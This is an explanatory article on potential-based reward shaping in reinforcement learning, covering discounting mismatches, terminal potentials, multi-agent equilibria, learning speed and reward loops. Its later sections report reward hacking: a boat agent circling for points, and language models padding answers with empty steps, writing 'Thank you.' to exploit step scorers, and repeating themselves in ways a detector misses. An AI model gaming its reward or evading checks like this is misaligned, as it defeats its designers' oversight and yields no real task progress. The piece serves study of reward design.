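Keeping the potential nonzero at a real ending makes the agent overvalue high-potential states, which is why the robot stalled. Setting it to 0 at a training cut-off makes the agent undervalue them, so it may learn to avoid the places the designer wanted it to visit. The right choice depends on both the task and what the learning program does at the time limit.

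### What the zero rule costs

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, all episodes from the same starting state get the same total shaping reward. Cipollone and colleagues point out that, in a task that gives a reward only at the goal, all episodes that miss the goal then have the same return, whether the agent came close or never moved. Shaping still gives some guidance to an agent that updates its estimates after each move, but it doesn't help a method that compares policies only by their total returns.

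Ng and Jordan's bicycle training compared policies on simulated rides of 500 steps, too short to reach the goal. If they had used a strict potential difference and set the potential to 0 at the end of each ride, the total shaping reward would have been the same for a rider heading towards the goal and one heading away from it. Their plain progress reward could guide the search because it did not cancel at the end.

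Cipollone and colleagues wanted the stronger guidance without giving up the original task. Their method first solves a simplified version, such as a map that records only which room the agent is in, and uses the resulting values as the potential for the full task. They deliberately leave the potentials of final states unchanged. One learner receives the shaped reward and chooses the moves. A second learns from the same moves using only the original reward, and they keep its policy. They proved that this policy converges to an optimal one for the original task, provided the second learner's algorithm can learn from another policy's moves and every action keeps some chance of being tried.

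### Credits and charges that don't match

The credit for entering a state and the charge for leaving it cancel only if the γ in the shaping reward is the one the learner uses to discount. Let γ_F be the discount factor in the shaping reward and γ the learner's own. What remains from each visit to a state, measured at the moment of arrival, is

(γ_F − γ)Φ(s)

Some designers leave γ out of the shaping formula, which is the same as setting γ_F = 1. The opposite mismatch, with γ_F below the learner's γ, can be worse. Suppose a designer sets both to 0.99, then raises the learner's γ to 0.999 to make it more far-sighted but forgets to update γ_F in the shaping code. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent starts 100 squares away.

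If the agent stays where it is, it earns −99 + 100 = 1 at every step, which is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 over unlimited time. If it walks straight to the goal, its shaping rewards are worth about 143. With matching discount factors, the shaping rewards would be worth exactly 100 in both cases. With the mismatch, the goal reward would have to exceed about 900 to get the agent to move.

Grześ tested the undiscounted difference in several mazes. In one, the agent got stuck in a dead-end corner that had a high potential because it was close to the goal in a straight line. A reward for time spent at high potential would encourage this, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that this reward was the cause, because agents with correctly discounted shaping and a negative potential also looped in that maze.

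The thesis also contains an unintended example of a mismatch. Grześ considered another remedy for the two goals, giving each a starting value of minus its potential, and reported that this fails when γ is below 89/99. That threshold follows from using the undiscounted difference, which makes the worthless goal worth 1,000(1 − γ) and the better one 100 + 10(1 − γ). With γ in the formula, the credit for entering a goal and the discounted starting value cancel, so the remedy works at any γ.

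Credits and charges can also fail to match if the potential changes during training. Many learning programs store past moves and learn from them again later. Suppose a move went from a state with potential 4 to one with potential 5, and both potentials have since doubled. Without discounting, the original shaping reward was 1. Recomputing both terms gives a valid potential difference of 10 − 8 = 2, but updating only the arrival state's potential gives 10 − 4 = 6, which mixes old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma notes that even the consistent version leaves the learner with a slightly different problem after every change, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the learner's estimates will settle.

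### Tasks without an end or a discount

A robot that cleans a building all year has no final state, and its owner may have no reason to value rubbish collected today above rubbish collected next month. Maximizing the average reward per step can be more natural for such tasks. Potential-based shaping still works in this setting, but only if the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor γ. After n steps the shaping rewards add up to Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). This sum divided by n approaches zero as n grows, so every policy keeps its original average reward.

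If the shaping term keeps the discount factor γ, the average shaping reward is −(1 − γ) times the average potential. Suppose the designer gives the kitchen a potential of 10 to encourage the robot to spend time there, and γ is 0.99. The robot then receives a shaping reward of −0.1 for every step it stays in the kitchen, which penalizes the behavior the designer wanted to encourage.

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to average rewards, which they said nobody had done before. They let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so the agent has to add the potential back before choosing an action, as in the discounted version. Their proof assumes that the shaping reward uses the best next action, but during learning the agent has only its current estimate of that action.

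In one example, a cleaning robot earns rewards for finding rubbish and is advised to "always keep a human visible", because people tend to leave rubbish about. A robot that followed this advice strictly would leave rooms without people dirty. In tests with such imperfect advice, an agent given the advice through shaping still learned the optimal policy, and learned it faster than an agent without advice. An agent that was forbidden to break the rule never learned the optimal policy.

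### Several learners

In a game with several learning agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimal policy to preserve. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria instead. Each player can have its own potential function, as long as it is 0 at the end of the game. They also proved that any other form of added reward changes the equilibria of some game.

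This guarantee is weaker for several agents than for one, because equilibria can differ in value. All the optimal policies of a single agent have the same expected return, so it doesn't matter which one it learns. Suppose two robots each choose between loading docks A and B. Each gets a reward of 2 if they meet at A, 1 if they meet at B and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at either dock is an equilibrium, since a robot that switches alone gets nothing.

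If each robot now has a potential of 3 at B and 0 elsewhere, it earns 3 on reaching B and loses 3 when the episode ends, so the total payoffs don't change. But robots that start with all their estimates at zero will probably prefer B first. Once both go there regularly, a robot that tries A finds nobody there and earns 0, so the pair can stay at B permanently with half the reward they could have had. This example is invented, and a different potential could just as well steer them to A. The problem can't occur in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss because, as Lu and colleagues note, all equilibria in such a game have the same expected payoff.

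A similar result holds for agents with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) proved that shaping leaves the true Pareto front unchanged, for one agent or many. The front consists of the outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Here too, the theorem preserves a set of outcomes, and the designer may care a great deal which one the agent reaches.

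### A base reward that is wrong

Suppose the designer of the four-state ring writes the +3 bonuses into the base reward, believing they are part of the task. With γ = 0.99, an agent at D then gets 100 for leaving and 123.9 for circling forever. Adding the potential lowers these to 91 and 114.9, so the agent still circles. The theorem still holds, because circling was the best policy for the task as written.

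Potential-based shaping doesn't change whether the reward a designer wrote can safely stand in for the one that would express what the designer wants. This follows from Skalse and colleagues' test for whether two rewards have the same optimal policies. Let R₁ be the reward that would express what the designer wants and R₂ the one the designer wrote. R₂ can safely stand in for R₁ if it passes the test with some set of state values Ψ. If we add a potential difference based on Φ to R₂, the new reward passes with Ψ − Φ exactly when R₂ passed with Ψ.

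The result of the test also depends on the discount factor and the transition probabilities. The ring with its bonuses is a safe stand-in at γ = 0.98, where leaving is still the best choice, but not at 0.99. A designer who sees an agent behave well under a mis-stated reward in one simulator has learned little about how it will behave in another.

Some designers have a program infer the base reward from people's judgements instead of writing it themselves. Skalse and colleagues studied the case in which people compare pairs of complete episodes and make more mistakes when the two are close in value. With unlimited comparisons, and mistakes that follow one particular formula, the program can work out the reward almost completely. It can't determine the reward for moves the agent can never make, or any potential-based shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state, but neither affects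 what the agent should do.

That result assumes that people's judgements reflect the reward they have in mind. Most of the dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiment gave a net reward for walking in a loop. A program that used their responses as the base reward would make the loop part of the task, and no choice of potential would remove it.

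## Does potential-based shaping make learning faster?

Potential-based shaping often makes learning faster, but the 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers which policies are optimal, not how many trials an agent needs to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount. Speed also depends on the learning algorithm, and even on constants in the potential that don't affect the optimal policy.

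### The 1999 grid worlds

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. According to Klassen's slides, a move went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of −1, and there was no discounting.

For the potential, they estimated how many steps the agent still needed. Away from the edges, a random slip is about as likely to take the agent closer to the goal as farther away, so an agent that aims for the goal gains 0.8 squares per step on average. From 8 squares away it needs about 10 steps, at a cost of 10. This gives

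Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) ÷ 0.8

where the Manhattan distance counts horizontal and vertical moves. They also tried half of Φ₀ as a potential.

In both graphs of the results that Klassen reproduces, the agent with Φ₀ learned fastest, the one with half of Φ₀ came next, and the one without shaping was slowest. Half of Φ₀ sped up learning even though it was wrong by a factor of two nearly everywhere.

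In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next target. This potential rises by 0.2t with each flag and gives no direction between flags, but the agent still learned faster with it than without shaping. It learned faster still with a more finely tuned estimate.

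The early grids made it easier to guess a good potential. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, these grids had no walls, so the Manhattan distance was also the length of the shortest path.

### The optimal value function as a potential

Both potentials were attempts to approximate V*(s), the expected return from state s under an optimal policy. Shaping lowers the value of each state by Φ(s), so if Φ = V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is 0 and the agent has nothing left to learn about the distant future.

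On the four-state ring with γ = 0.99, V* is 100 at D and about 94.06 at A. With Φ = V*, the two moves available at D earn

leaving: 100 + 0 − 100 = 0

going on to A: −1 + 0.99 × 94.06 − 100 ≈ −7.9

An agent that considers only its next reward makes the right choice in every state, because the best action earns 0 on average and any worse action earns less.

But a designer who knew V* would have no need for learning. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of V*, multiplied by a scale η, as the potential. In tests on 40 Atari games with 10 million steps of training, a scale of about 2 gave the best overall scores. The game-by-game comparison overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of six scales for each game after seeing the results. The proof that learning converges covers only scales below (1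 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, so it does not apply to a scale of 2.

### A head start in the table

Wiewiora compared two agents that keep their Q-values in a table. One gets the shaping reward and starts with every Q-value at 0. The other gets only the base reward, but its Q-values in each state s start at Φ(s). Wiewiora showed that if the two agents have the same experiences, they make the same updates.

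We can check this on the ring, with the potentials 6 for C and 9 for D, γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.5. Both agents move from C to D and pay 1. The gap between the old estimate and the new information is

with the shaping reward: −1 + (0.99 × 9 − 6) + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 1.91

with the starting values: −1 + 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 1.91

Each agent adds half of this to its entry for the move. The shaped agent's entry goes from 0 to 0.955 and the other's from 6 to 6.955, so they still differ by 6. The same cancellation happens at every later update, because the entries for a state s always differ by Φ(s).

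The two agents also behave alike. If an agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, either always or most of the time with random actions otherwise, its choice depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state, and Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state. Wiewiora's proof is for Q-learning, but the result extends to Sarsa, including the version with traces that Randløv used for the bicycle.

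A fixed potential therefore gives this kind of agent only a one-time head start, even though the shaping reward arrives at every step. For this reason, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly when the states are discrete. Even a perfect potential (Φ = V*) leaves the agent something to learn. Both actions at D start at 100, and the value of going on to A can't fall towards 92.1 until the agent tries it.

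A bad potential is a bad set of starting values, which the agent has to unlearn. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high and moves have no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because each move the agent tries turns out worse than expected and it goes on to try others. This may partly explain why half of Φ₀ worked in 1999. If the tables started at zero, halving Φ₀ was equivalent to setting the starting values too high, which is safer than setting them too low.

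### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same number to the potential of every state except the end state changes the individual rewards but adds no information about which states are better. The table gives the shaping reward with γ = 0.99 when a step forward raises the potential by 1 and a step back lowers it by 1.

| Potential now | Step forward | Stand still | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|
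| −100 | 1.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −1 | −1.99 |

At a potential of −100, an agent earns a shaping reward of 1 per step for standing still. Over an infinite run, every other route from that state earns the same total of 100, but an untrained agent can't know this. If its Q-values start at 0 and the base reward is 0 until the goal, any move it tries looks better than the moves it hasn't tried, even a step back, so it tends to repeat whatever it did first. At a potential of 100, every move it tries looks worse than the untried ones, including the right move, so it has to try them all.

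Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which constant avoids both problems. The first update raises an entry only if the total reward for the move is above (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting Q-value. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential adds b to every reward except the last. If the base reward is r at each ordinary step, the right choice is therefore

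b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

With Q₀ = 0 and a base reward of −1 per step, b is 1, which lowers the potential by 100 at γ = 0.99. The top row of the table is then correct, because adding the base reward turns its rewards into 0.99, 0 and −0.99.

They first showed that V* can fail as a potential. On a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V*, agents with Q-values starting at −1 or 1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps, while agents with Q-values starting at 0 learned it quickly. They then tried three starting Q-values with several constants on a grid where only the goal gave a reward. For each starting value, only the predicted constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

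When each step gave a reward of −1, adding the right constant to the potential worked very quickly in some runs and not at all in others. The constant isn't added to the end state, whose potential has to stay at 0, so if every other state has a large negative potential, the agent gets a large bonus for ending the episode in any way. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 when an episode ran out of time, and some agents kept returning to the place where that had happened.

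Shifting the potential is more attractive with a neural network, which has no table to fill in beforehand. Müller and Kudenko tested this with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a network. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and each step costs 1. They used the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and did best with 1, the predicted value. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step. It learned faster than without shaping for every constant of zero or below, but had hardly any success with positive constants.

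Shifting the potential did not get all of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents to learn. The agents used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts a policy network directly and uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each state is. In the small room with a wall, when the agents could see only a 5-by-5 patch of squares, three of ten with a shortest-path potential never learned and went in loops. In those runs, the undiscounted total reward was 2.51 to 2.77 for an episode that timed out and at most 2.14 for one that reached the goal. Two of ten agents still never learned when the potential was shifted so that standing still was penalized, although the bonus for standing still had seemed a likely cause. All ten agents without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar do not determine the cause of the failures.

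### The reward horizon

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) defined the reward horizon to measure how long a task delays useful feedback. It is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it can reliably judge from the rewards whether the first decision was good. In backgammon with a reward only for winning, the horizon is most of the game, but shaping with Φ = V* shortens it to a single move.

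They analysed an algorithm that takes one state at a time and tries every possible plan up to the horizon. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4 plans of one move, 1,024 of five moves and over a million of ten, so the learning time grows exponentially with the horizon. It also depends on the number of states a good policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states. On this account, shaping helps by bringing useful feedback closer to the decision, which lets an agent ignore most of a very large task.

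Laud and DeJong tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker. They delayed an extra reward that already worked well, giving its average every 5 or 15 actions instead of giving the reward after each one. An episode lasted about 30 actions.

| Extra reward arrives | Episodes until the walker averages 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
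| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

This is good evidence that delay matters, but it is not specific to potential-based shaping. Laud's thesis describes the walker's extra reward as a progress estimator, which need not preserve the optimal policy.

In the thesis, Laud repeated the test with true potentials on a 100-by-100 grid. Laud divided the grid into bands and gave each a nearly constant potential, so the agent got useful feedback only when it crossed into the next band. Learning slowed with each increase in band width from 1 step to 10. With a band of 198 steps, the whole length of the route, the agent learned about as slowly as without shaping.

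In another test on the same grid, Laud used V* as the potential and started the Q-values at random numbers between −75 and 75. After 2 million moves, the shaped agents' routes were within a few hundred steps of the best possible. The unshaped agent took about 19 million moves to find a route shorter than 5,000 steps. However, Laud calculated these potentials from the known solution, which a designer with a new task doesn't have.

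### A running humanoid

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of shaping on a much larger task. The team used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds by controlling its ten leg joints. The base reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and effort. Three further terms rewarded an upright body, a height near 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. One group of agents received these terms directly at every step, a second received the change in them as a potential difference, and a third received only the base reward.

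| Measure | Potential-based | Direct | Base reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between ten training runs | 0.946 | 1.905 | 2.025 |
| Average body height | 0.639 m | 0.596 m | not reported |

The potential-based agents learned only slightly faster than the others and ended with a slightly higher base reward. Their main advantage was that their performance hardly depended on the weights of the extra terms. Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large direct rewards led the robot to satisfy those terms at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, since a runner naturally leans and sways.

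The heights show the same difference. Agents rewarded directly for height kept their bodies close to the 0.6-metre target, while the potential-based agents ran about 4 centimetres taller. That is an improvement if the designer meant 0.6 metres only as a hint, but if the robot has to fit under something, the height requirement belongs in the base reward.

Without shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Potential-based shaping isn't supposed to change which gait is best, so it presumably kept agents from getting stuck in a poor gait, as the unshaped ones did.

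Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping reward because they found that training was unstable with it, so the comparison doesn't quite test the theorem's formula. With the learner's γ of 0.99, the omission adds a hundredth of Φ to the reward at each step, so the robot still had a small incentive to be upright and near the target height for its own sake.

### Good, bad and perfect potentials in 2026

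Khabibullaev and Dandekar fixed their main comparisons before running the experiment, which makes it one of the more trustworthy tests. Besides the one-sided bonus, they tested two potentials in the rooms with a wall or a line of lava. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The scores below are averages of ten runs. They range from 0 to 1 and are higher when an agent learns earlier and succeeds more often.

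| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 squares | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 squares | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 by 7 squares | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 squares | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava room, unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. The shortest-path potential clearly helped by leading agents through it. The straight-line potential, which often points at the lava, gave no detectable benefit. With the wall, unshaped agents already learned well, so shaping could add little and could do harm. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential significantly slowed learning (p = 0.002). The shortest-path average was even lower because three runs never learned, but with so few runs that difference could be chance (p = 0.22).

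Shaping also made agents fall into the lava more often early in training. With the larger view, 53% of early episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. Falling into the lava ends the episode at a potential of 0, while every other square except the goal has a negative potential. Halfway along, a step into the lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while a step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. As with the office robot's broken decorations, this bonus gives no advantage overall, but the agent has to learn that by experience, which would be expensive with a real robot.

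Other recent results are mixed. In *SLOPE* (2026), adding a potential to an existing method substantially improved learning on two robot tasks, peg insertion and pick-and-place. In *RECREG* (2026), an automatically generated potential made learning less stable in a grid world and left one agent with a suboptimal policy. Another agent collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

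Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested the ideal potential on a task where V* is known. Their agent is a broker who trades shares with clients and must limit trading costs and the risk of holding stock. With V* as the potential, the average reward for each trade is 0 at the best trading rate and falls with the square of the distance from it. They trained five pairs of PPO agents that were identical except for the shaping. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in only three of the five pairs. Unshaped agents fell about 6 to 7 short of the best possible payoff, and even the ideal potential did not reliably close that gap.

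The network was large enough for the job, because it could imitate the best trades when Wong and Campajola trained it on them. The unshaped agents' critics, however, rated the better of two nearby trades higher in only 51.7% of 120 comparisons, about what random guessing would achieve.

The lack of discounting may explain why the ideal potential didn't help more. With Φ = V*, the next reward is enough to judge an action. Jeon and colleagues note that a well-chosen potential therefore allows a much lower discount factor. Wong and Campajola kept γ at 1 over 5,000 steps, so the penalty for one bad trade was mixed with random variation from thousands of later trades. They didn't try a lower discount factor, which would be the natural next test.

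## Do reward loops still occur, and is the 1999 remedy used?

Reward loops still occur. Since 1999, researchers have reported them in a toy robot, a racing game and, most recently, language models that pad their answers with steps that earn reward. Some research groups use potential differences to prevent loops, but people who write rewards for cars and robots usually add up hand-tuned terms and adjust them when the behaviour looks wrong.

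### A robot that backed up along its track

In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran Sarsa on board a small wheeled robot and gave the robot two tasks. According to later accounts, one was to stay on a marked path, using the actions forward, left and right. Vamplew expected the robot to drive forward and follow the bends. But the robot could zig-zag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of moves, so it drove along the first straight stretch, backed up and drove along it again.

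If the robot received the same reward everywhere on the path, looping gave it no more reward per step than following the path would have. The loop's advantage was probably that a robot that never reaches a bend is less likely to lose the path.

A reward for the robot's position along the track would have removed the advantage of going back, but the robot's sensors couldn't measure its position. A potential that rose along the track would have needed the same measurement. Vamplew instead added a reward for the forward action. This isn't a potential difference, because the robot keeps the reward even after backing up. It can still work, since a robot that spends part of each lap backing up drives forward less often than one that follows the path.

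### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

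This has the same structure as the 1990s cases, because the targets mark partial progress and the agent can collect the same ones repeatedly. It is also clearer evidence than the 1998 bicycle case that a loop can earn more reward than completing the task, because OpenAI reported that circling earned more points than was possible by completing the course normally.

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, gave the boat as an example of badly designed reward shaping. It explained that a shaping reward can change the optimal policy if it isn't potential-based, and that the reward for hitting targets had changed it.

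Whether this is right depends on what we count as the base reward. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, so they used it as the reward and added nothing to it. The score is then the base reward, and circling is better than racing in the task as written. Adding a potential difference would not change that, because it doesn't correct a wrong base reward.

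Krakovna and colleagues instead treated finishing quickly as the real task and the targets as extra reward. On that reading their diagnosis is correct, since a target that gives reward every time it reappears, with no later deduction, can't be a potential difference. But nobody had written a reward for finishing. To apply the 1999 remedy, a designer would first have to replace the score with such a reward, and could then add a potential that rises along the course. Replacing the score would already stop the agent from earning reward in the lagoon, so the potential would only help it find the finish line sooner.

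OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, using human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. All three are ways to get the base reward right.

### Language models that pad their answers

Developers train language models to solve mathematics problems by rewarding a correct final answer. This reward comes only after many steps of reasoning, so they face the same late-reward problem as the designers of the 1990s. One response is to use a process reward model, a second model trained to score each step, and to add its scores as extra reward for partial progress.

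Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added step scores to the reward for correct answers and trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training with the reward for correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data and fell further in later passes.

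The model had learned to write more and more steps. In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The answer began with short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and continued with steps of a single word or an emoji. Even these scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole answer had a return of 146. A correct answer received a reward of 5 in the main experiments, so about 40 empty steps at 0.12 would add as much reward as solving the problem.

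Gao and colleagues checked this explanation by padding correct solutions. Solutions with added nonsense steps, or with one middle step repeated, received far more reward than the originals. Even with a fixed penalty for each step, some padded solutions received more reward than the originals.

This works like a positive reward cycle, because each empty step earns a little reward, changes nothing that matters for the answer, and leaves the model free to write another. It isn't strictly a cycle, since a language model's state includes everything it has written so far and therefore never repeats.

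Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw a related failure in the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained it on the sum of the scores for its solution steps, training collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, its average over five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Their process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to mistakes in carrying it out, so Qwen learned to plan without ever solving the problem. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

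*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a model that judged answers and wrote critiques of them. The model earned extra reward when its critiques resembled those of human reviewers. Late in training it wrote the same critique again and again, and its extra reward rose while its judgements got worse. In response, the researchers changed the instructions for the program that compared the critiques, so that it checked for repetition first.

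*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) deals with agents that use tools to carry out tasks. One of its extra rewards depends on whether a language model judges that the agent has repeatedly tried to fix a problem and test the result. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

### Which repairs telescope?

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, Clip and Delta. If r is the score of a step, Clip replaces it with

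min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Steps that score above η earn nothing and the rest incur a penalty, so padding can't raise the total. The penalties don't cancel, however. If η is 0.95, a sound solution with ten steps that each score 0.9 loses 0.5, while one with two such steps loses only 0.1.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no extra reward. For a solution with four steps, the extra rewards are

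(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ + 0 = r₁

Delta's rewards telescope like potential differences, so adding steps doesn't change their total. From any point onwards, however, they sum to the score of the step the model is about to write, whereas potential-based shaping rewards sum to minus the potential of the state before that step, which the model can no longer change.

That can change which step is best. Suppose one first step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, and another scores 0.3 and leads to one 70% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 5, the first has an expected return of 0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9 and the second 0.3 + 3.5 = 3.8. To maximize its return, the model should choose the first, even though it is less likely to lead to a correct answer. The same trade-off occurs at every later step except the last.

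Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score of any step. The minimum doesn't telescope either, but padding can't raise it. Their method gives nearly all the weight to the worst step, so a model can't make up for one mistake with a lot of good planning.

The table compares these repairs using invented numbers. A correct answer has three steps, scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The padded version adds ten steps scoring 0.2 each. The third answer is only "Thank you.", which scores 0.95. The threshold for Clip is 0.7. The potential is 0.5 before the model starts writing and 0 when it has finished. The table omits the reward for a correct answer.

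| Extra reward | Three-step answer | With padding | "Thank you." | Telescopes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 2.6 | 4.6 | 0.95 | No |
| Clip | 0 | −5 | 0 | No |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | No |
| Potential difference | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |

All four repairs stop padding from increasing an answer's reward, but only the potential difference gives every answer the same total shaping reward, so only the reward for correctness determines which answer is best.

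The "Thank you." column is based on results from Cheng and colleagues. Training on the lowest step score was stable for over 200 steps, and the model's average rose to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached with rewards for correct answers alone. Around step 270, however, it began to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to later text, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. These runs used only step scores, so there was no base reward whose optimal policy a potential could preserve. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented the failure in the main experiment and raised the average to 53.3.

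Gao and colleagues' repairs removed the damage but added little accuracy. On the small model, accuracy was 30.6% without step scores, 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. Across six models, using both repairs changed accuracy by between -0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding only correct answers, when each model gave its most likely answer. When the models chose their words with some randomness, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points.

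*Lean4AgenticRL* uses a simpler repair, a set of fixed checks for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. A step that fails a check gets −1 and any other step gets 0. The agent can't earn anything from this part of the reward, but the designers have to foresee each pattern. Cheng and colleagues ran into this difficulty in another experiment, where a model wrote long, repetitive answers that the answer checker still marked correct. They withheld the reward from answers flagged by a repetition detector, and the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

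### Potentials in the training of language models

In 2026, several groups explicitly based their step rewards on the 1999 theorem. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a model's prediction of how much text is still to come as the potential. This rewards a word that seems to bring the answer closer to its end, without rewarding short answers as such. The paper states that this leaves the task unchanged if the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the base return and the predictor stays fixed while the language model learns.

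Other methods reward a difference in potential but give up the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools, and its potential at each step is how well the model would answer if it had to stop there. The reward for a tool call is the resulting change in potential. *TACO* presents the shaping theorem as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", partly because the training method applies the signal to whole attempts and rescales it within a group of attempts.

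Training on groups raises a more general difficulty. Many of these methods have the model write several answers to the same question and reward each answer by how it compares with the others. If every answer ends at a potential of 0, the comparison cancels the shaping, as it would have with Ng and Jordan's short bicycle rides.

The sum is useful in such a comparison only if it differs between answers. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) builds its extra reward from differences between the scores of successive partial answers, starting from a score of 0 for the question, so the sum is the score of the finished answer. This prevents padding from accumulating reward, and the intermediate steps don't need to be scored. But the model being trained can influence the final score, so that score acts as an ordinary reward for reasoning that the scoring model rates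 highly.

*SHAPE* (2026) departs from the theorem to make the model prefer shorter reasoning, a change that a strictly policy-invariant reward couldn't make. Its discount factor depends on the length of each step, so long reasoning with little progress earns less.

Outside language-model training, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) comes closer to the original use. It addresses tasks that give a reward only at the goal, and constructs the potential with help from a model that can interpret images. It also requires a potential of 0 in every terminal state, following Grześ's rule.

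### What designers of driving rewards do

Papers that mention potentials aren't a fair sample of how people write rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for automated driving, most from leading conferences and journals. They were confident that 13 used shaping rewards and thought two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars, for example, to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, or not to change lanes.

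They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Eight of these ten used shaping:

| Among the eight papers with shaping | Number |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged that they used shaping | 2 |
| Discussed its undesirable effects | 1 |
| Separated shaping rewards from the base reward | 0 |
| Discussed policy invariance or a similar guarantee | 0 |

The fourth row follows almost inevitably from the third, because the theorem compares a task with and without its extra reward. If a designer never writes the task's own reward and the extra reward separately, nobody can tell whether the extra reward changed the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues admit their classification was partly subjective for this reason.

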